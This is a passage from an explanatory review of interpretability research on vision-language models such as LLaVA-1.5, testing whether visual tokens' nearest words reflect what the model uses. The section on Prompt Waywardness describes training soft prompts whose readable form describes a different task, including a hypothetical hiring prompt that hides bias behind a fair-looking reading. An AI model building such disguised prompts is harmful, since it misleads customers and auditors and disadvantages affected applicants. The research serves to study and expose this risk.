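Even in LLaVA-1.5, a token's nearest word doesn't reliably identify its group. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike* that the average of the language model's sink tokens lies nearest to "jav", but many individual sinks do not. Sorting tokens by their nearest word therefore misclassified a substantial share of these sinks as alive. Fan's team may have left some sinks in place for the same reason. Kim's team got better results by comparing each token with the average vector of every group, including the alive one.

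The same study tested the groups with three existing methods that speed up LLaVA-1.5 by discarding visual tokens. FastV discards tokens that receive little attention, DART discards near-duplicates, and DivPrune keeps the most varied set it can. Kim and colleagues discarded half of the tokens with each method, then did the same while protecting one group from removal. The table shows how much the protection changed the average score over ten benchmarks.

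| Method | Alive tokens protected | Dead tokens protected |
|---|---|---|
| FastV | +1.14% | +0.09% |
| DART | +1.26% | −0.10% |
| DivPrune | +1.25% | +0.93% |

Protecting alive tokens helped every time, as expected if they carry the image's content. The size of the benefit is uncertain, though. If 60% of the tokens are alive, keeping them all leaves more than half of the tokens, and Kim's team doesn't explain how it stayed within the limit.

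The result for dead tokens under DivPrune is harder to reconcile with the idea that they are useless. Of the 288 tokens kept, half of LLaVA-1.5's total, about 173 were dead. That left room for about 115 others, so at least two-thirds of the alive tokens were removed, yet the average score rose. Kim and colleagues suggest that dead tokens matter as a group, though they say their measurements don't establish this as the cause. Each dead token receives little attention, but together they receive a fair amount, and removing many of them changes how the remaining tokens interact. Fan's team removed only dead tokens, which may be why it saw no harm.

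### Answers that come from other patches

One of Fan's test images shows a small "9" that fits inside a single patch, surrounded by green. When asked for the colour, LLaVA-1.5 answered "green". None of the nearest words for the digit's patch was related to green, at the input or in any later layer. The model still answered "green" when the researchers recoloured the digit blue, but its answer changed with the colour of the surroundings.

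The lookup may well have been right about this patch, since the answer evidently did not depend on the digit's own colour. The model does not necessarily use the digit's patch to answer a question about the digit. Assuming that it does would have led to a wrong prediction, either that the model couldn't name a colour or that it would detect the blue. This is a single image, but it fits the team's broader finding that the model often gives the background's colour when the digit's colour is different.

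Neo and colleagues tested how far LLaVA-1.5 depends on the tokens where an object appears. They chose COCO photographs with one small object of interest and kept only those in which the model recognised the object normally but not after they covered it with noise. They then used the unaltered photographs and replaced some of the visual tokens with an average token computed from 50,000 other images. Unlike a vector of zeros, the average token has a realistic length.

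They measured the effect of the replacement in three ways: whether the object disappeared from the model's description, whether the answer to "Is there a … in this image?" changed from yes to no, and whether the model got a specific question wrong, such as "What is on the bed?" Each percentage is the share of initially correct answers that became wrong after the replacement.

| Tokens replaced in LLaVA-1.5 | Average number | Description | Yes or no | Specific question |
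|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those on the object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| The same and their immediate neighbours | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| The same and neighbours up to two patches away | 60 | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| Those with the most influence on a "yes" answer | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random tokens | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Unusually long tokens | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

The paper's headline drop of over 70% occurred only when the neighbouring tokens were replaced too. When only the object's own tokens were replaced, the model still got most answers right, presumably because CLIP had already spread information about the object to nearby patches. Replacing unusually long tokens had little effect, which agrees with what Fan's team found when it removed sinks.

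The figures for descriptions and yes-or-no questions are probably less precise than they look. The filtered collection has 4,318 images, but apart from the random baseline, every LLaVA-1.5 percentage in those two columns is a multiple of 1/39. For example, the 72% is 28 out of 39. If it is based on only 39 images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 83%. The figures for a related model, LLaVA-Phi, don't show this pattern, and the same replacement spoiled 83% of its descriptions.

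Since Fan's team found the right label for only about 2% of an object's tokens at the input, most of the tokens that Neo's team replaced probably had no fitting label nearby. The model still depended on those tokens, so the lack of a fitting label doesn't show that the model doesn't use a token.

The experiment can't show whether it matters that a token's nearest words fit the object, because replacing a token removes everything in it. A slightly modified version could test the lookup by replacing only object tokens that have the label among their nearest words, then replacing an equal number of object tokens that don't, and comparing the damage.

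Neo and colleagues also studied how information gets from the object's tokens to the answer, which LLaVA-1.5 produces at the last position in the input. They blocked that position from attending to the object's tokens and their immediate neighbours, then repeated the specific questions. With the block in all layers, the model kept 67% of its correct answers, compared with only 13% when the same tokens were removed. Much of the information must therefore reach the answer through other positions, such as the words of the question.

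The effect of the block also depended on which layers it covered. It had no effect in layers 1 to 10, and in layers 15 to 24 it left 82% of the answers correct. The object's tokens have passed through many layers by the time the last position draws on them, so their nearest words may have changed since the input.

Even so, many answers seem to need little of that processing. Fan's team retrained LLaVA-1.5 without the attention updates to visual tokens, and separately without the feed-forward updates. Its score on general questions stayed at 58.7 in one case and fell to 57.8 in the other. Its score on finding described objects fell from 54.0 to 37.2 and 50.6, respectively. The main paper reports 37.2 for the version without attention updates, but the supplement reports it for the version without feed-forward updates, so it isn't clear which kind of update matters more for this task. For general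 questions, at least, the input seems a sensible place to look for what the model uses.

### Readable models do not write better captions

If models relied on their tokens being close to words, we might expect models with more readable tokens to describe images better. Krojer and colleagues had each of their nine models caption 300 images, and GPT-4o rated the captions from 1 to 10.

| Language model | Readable with nearest-word lookup | Caption score with CLIP | With SigLIP | With DINOv2 |
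|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 34–62% | 6.60 | 6.75 | 4.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20–50% | 6.79 | 6.95 | 4.46 |
| Qwen2-7B | below 20% | 7.08 | 6.77 | 4.54 |

Qwen2, whose tokens mostly lie near fragments of program code, wrote captions at least as good as OLMo's. The choice of encoder made a much bigger difference than the choice of language model. Models with DINOv2 scored more than two points below the others, although their tokens were about as readable. Krojer's team concludes that caption quality and readability aren't correlated.

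This comparison does not show whether the readable tokens within one model matter more than the unreadable ones. Qwen2 may be better at generating text, which would hide a disadvantage in its input. But how sensible a model's nearest words look is not a good basis for choosing a model for its captions.

### A prompt that reads as a different task

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, deliberately tried to force a conflict between words and behaviour. They trained soft prompts to do one task while their nearest words described another, using a frozen GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The procedure was as follows:

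1. Choose a task, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, and a text that has nothing to do with it.
2. Look up the text's tokens in the embedding matrix and use their rows as the starting values of the prompt.
3. Place the prompt with the review and measure how badly GPT-2 does the task.
4. Add a penalty for moving away from the rows of the text, and adjust the prompt, and nothing else, to reduce the total.
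5. After 2,000 steps, replace each of the prompt's vectors with its nearest word and compare the result with the text.

The quantity that training reduces is

loss = task loss + γ × ‖p − e‖² / L

where p is the prompt, e is the sequence of embedding-matrix rows for the text, L is the number of tokens, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. With γ at 0, this is ordinary prompt training. A very large γ would hold the prompt at the text itself and ruin its performance. The researchers mostly used 0.01.

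They repeated this for five tasks and 62 texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large text collection. The overlap score in the table measures how many words the reading and the intended text share, and 100% is a perfect match.

| Task | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Overlap with the unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two grades | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
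| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer wanted | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

One prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest words formed a complete instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another graded film reviews, but its nearest words read as a line of C++ code. Prompts whose nearest words described the correct task did no better than prompts whose nearest words described something irrelevant. Both kinds lost about 1.5% of their accuracy on average compared with unrestricted prompts.

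This is possible because a word is the nearest one for a whole region of vectors, not just its own row. In the three-word vocabulary of dog (1, 0, 0), grass (0, 1, 0) and red (0, 0, 1), the vectors (6, 3, 2) and (6, −5, 4) are both nearest to "dog" but point in quite different directions. A deep network can respond very differently to two vectors in the same region, and training only has to find one that produces the desired output.

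The effect was weaker in smaller models and with very short texts. For the two-grade film reviews, the loss in accuracy fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to 0.2% in the largest, with 1.5 billion. Texts of four tokens were much harder to match, with an overlap below 60%, presumably because a shorter prompt has fewer values to adjust. LLaVA-1.5 has a far larger language model and 576 visual tokens, so the same effect should be easily possible there.

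The effect may not occur in LLaVA. Khashabi's prompts started at the unrelated text and the penalty kept them there, while a projector starts from random weights and nothing pushes its outputs toward misleading words. A projector must also produce suitable vectors for every image with the same weights, whereas a soft prompt is a single fixed sequence. Khashabi's team chose the nearest word by dot product instead of cosine, but argues that the result should hold for most ways of measuring closeness. The experiment shows that nearest words can be entirely wrong about what an input does, but it doesn't measure how often this happens when nobody has tried to cause it.

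When the match was imperfect, a few of the stray words fit the task. In a prompt for grading reviews, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep", and in one for sorting news, the word "and" became "Category". These are selected examples, but they suggest that the task can push a vector towards a relevant word when the penalty doesn't prevent it.

Khashabi and colleagues also see a security risk. A soft prompt sold for ranking job applications could put a minority group at a disadvantage even though its nearest words describe a fair procedure. A customer who checked only those words would be falsely reassured.

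Krojer's team cites *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature* (Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues, 2023) as challenging the view that soft prompts are word-like. Neo's team cites the same paper for the claims that soft prompts differ greatly from ordinary text and that their vectors are typically much longer than those of ordinary text. By shrinking LLaVA's visual tokens, Fan's team showed that length alone can keep a vector's nearest words from predicting what the model does.

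### From a word back to an image

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, reversed the usual direction by starting with a word such as "Jupiter" and looking for an image whose vectors resemble the word's. The image should look like Jupiter if the vectors are close because they reflect shared content, and like noise if they are close only by coincidence.

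The team used Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers. They ran the word through the language model, took its vector at a chosen layer, and subtracted the average vector of 100 other words. For the image, they took the patch vectors at the same layer and subtracted the average patch vector of a plain grey picture. These subtractions remove what all words or all patches have in common, which should also reduce the influence of hubs.

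The image starts grey. At each of 600 steps, the method adjusts it to raise the cosine similarity between the word's vector and a weighted average of the patches. The weights are higher for patches near the centre and patches that already resemble the word.

Without constraints, this kind of search tends to find patterns that raise the cosine in one model but don't look like anything recognizable. To make such patterns less likely, the researchers built the image from layers of coarse and fine detail and applied random shifts and noise at every step. They then showed the result to GPT-5, which was not used to make it, and asked for a one-word guess.

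When the question named the category, such as by asking which animal the image shows, GPT-5 recognised more than 50% of the animals, 70% of the seasons, 50% of the activities and 30% of the celebrations at layer 1. Without that hint, it reliably recognised only animals. The hint matters most for seasons, since there are only four and a blind guess would be right 25% of the time.

Here GPT-5 had to come up with the word itself, which is a stricter test than judging a list of words. The result is good evidence, especially for animals, that closeness between image and word vectors in the early layers reflects real visual content. An unrecognisable image doesn't show that the vectors were misaligned, because the search itself may have failed, so the researchers treat their figures as a lower limit.

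The experiment also differs from nearest-word lookup in that its word vectors come from layer 1 and later, not from the embedding matrix. A second difference is that GPT-5 identifies the images, so the result doesn't show whether Gemma would identify an image with its own "Jupiter" direction as Jupiter.

### The reviewer's objection

Krojer and colleagues presented the contextual lookup at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. One reviewer asked how they knew that the retrieved words influenced the model's behaviour and were not just a side effect. In an appendix about the review process, they write that the short answer is "we don't". The objection also applies to the plain lookup.

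Several months before submitting the paper, the researchers tried to test this by setting either 30% of the readable tokens or 30% of the unreadable ones to zero and comparing how much the captions suffered. They judged a token's readability by its cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour. Some of the language models "behaved quite strangely", and the researchers considered the results too preliminary to share.

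Using zeros may have been part of the problem. A vector of zeros is unlike anything these models normally receive, especially where visual tokens have large norms, so a strange caption might reflect the zeros more than the missing content. Using Neo's average token instead avoids this. A high cosine is also a doubtful sign of readability, because a hub can have a high cosine with every patch.

In their reply, the researchers argued that a paper can establish a pattern without showing how that pattern affects the output. They thought a hurried final section on practical benefits would do more harm than good, and that interpretability papers often fail in a different way, by testing only one or two models. They preferred to check the pattern thoroughly and leave its effects to a separate study.

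That division of the work is reasonable, as long as nobody treats the first half as settling the second. The paper lists the lack of a demonstrated link to behaviour among its limitations. But for anyone who wants to know how the model interprets a token, the reviewer's question is the main one.

### Moving a token towards another word

Krojer's team expects that pushing visual tokens towards different neighbours would often change the caption or the answer, but says this still needs rigorous testing. In the photograph of the dog on the lawn, a researcher could move the dog's tokens towards "cat" and ask the model what is lying on the grass.

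The arithmetic shows why the size of the move matters. Suppose a visual token h has a length of 100, a cosine of 0.12 with "dog" and a cosine of 0.06 with "cat", and suppose for simplicity that the two word vectors are perpendicular. The token's components along the two words are then 12 and 6. To swap them, the researcher computes

h′ = h + 6 × (cat − dog)

where "cat" and "dog" stand for the word vectors scaled to length 1. The new token is exactly as long as the old one, and "cat" now ranks above "dog". But the cosine between the old and the new token is

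(10,000 − 36) / 10,000 ≈ 0.996

so the token has hardly moved. If the model still answered "dog", it might be ignoring the direction of the word, or the change might be too small to notice among everything else in the token. An answer of "cat" after such a small edit would be strong evidence that the word's direction matters.

A useful experiment would therefore try moves of several sizes. It would have to edit the neighbouring patches too, since Neo's results show that editing the object's own tokens is often not enough. It would also need moves of equal size towards unrelated words and in random directions, because a large enough move in any direction will probably spoil the answer. The prediction is that a move towards "cat", but not one towards "bicycle", should produce "cat".

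To judge the size of the effect, the researcher also needs a comparison, such as replacing the dog's tokens completely with tokens from a photograph of a cat. This should give "cat" nearly every time if the replacement works at all. If it changed 90 answers out of 100 and swapping only the word components changed 60, most of what the model uses would lie along the directions the lookup measures. If the swap changed only two answers, the nearest words could still describe the image accurately, but the model would be getting its answer from something else.
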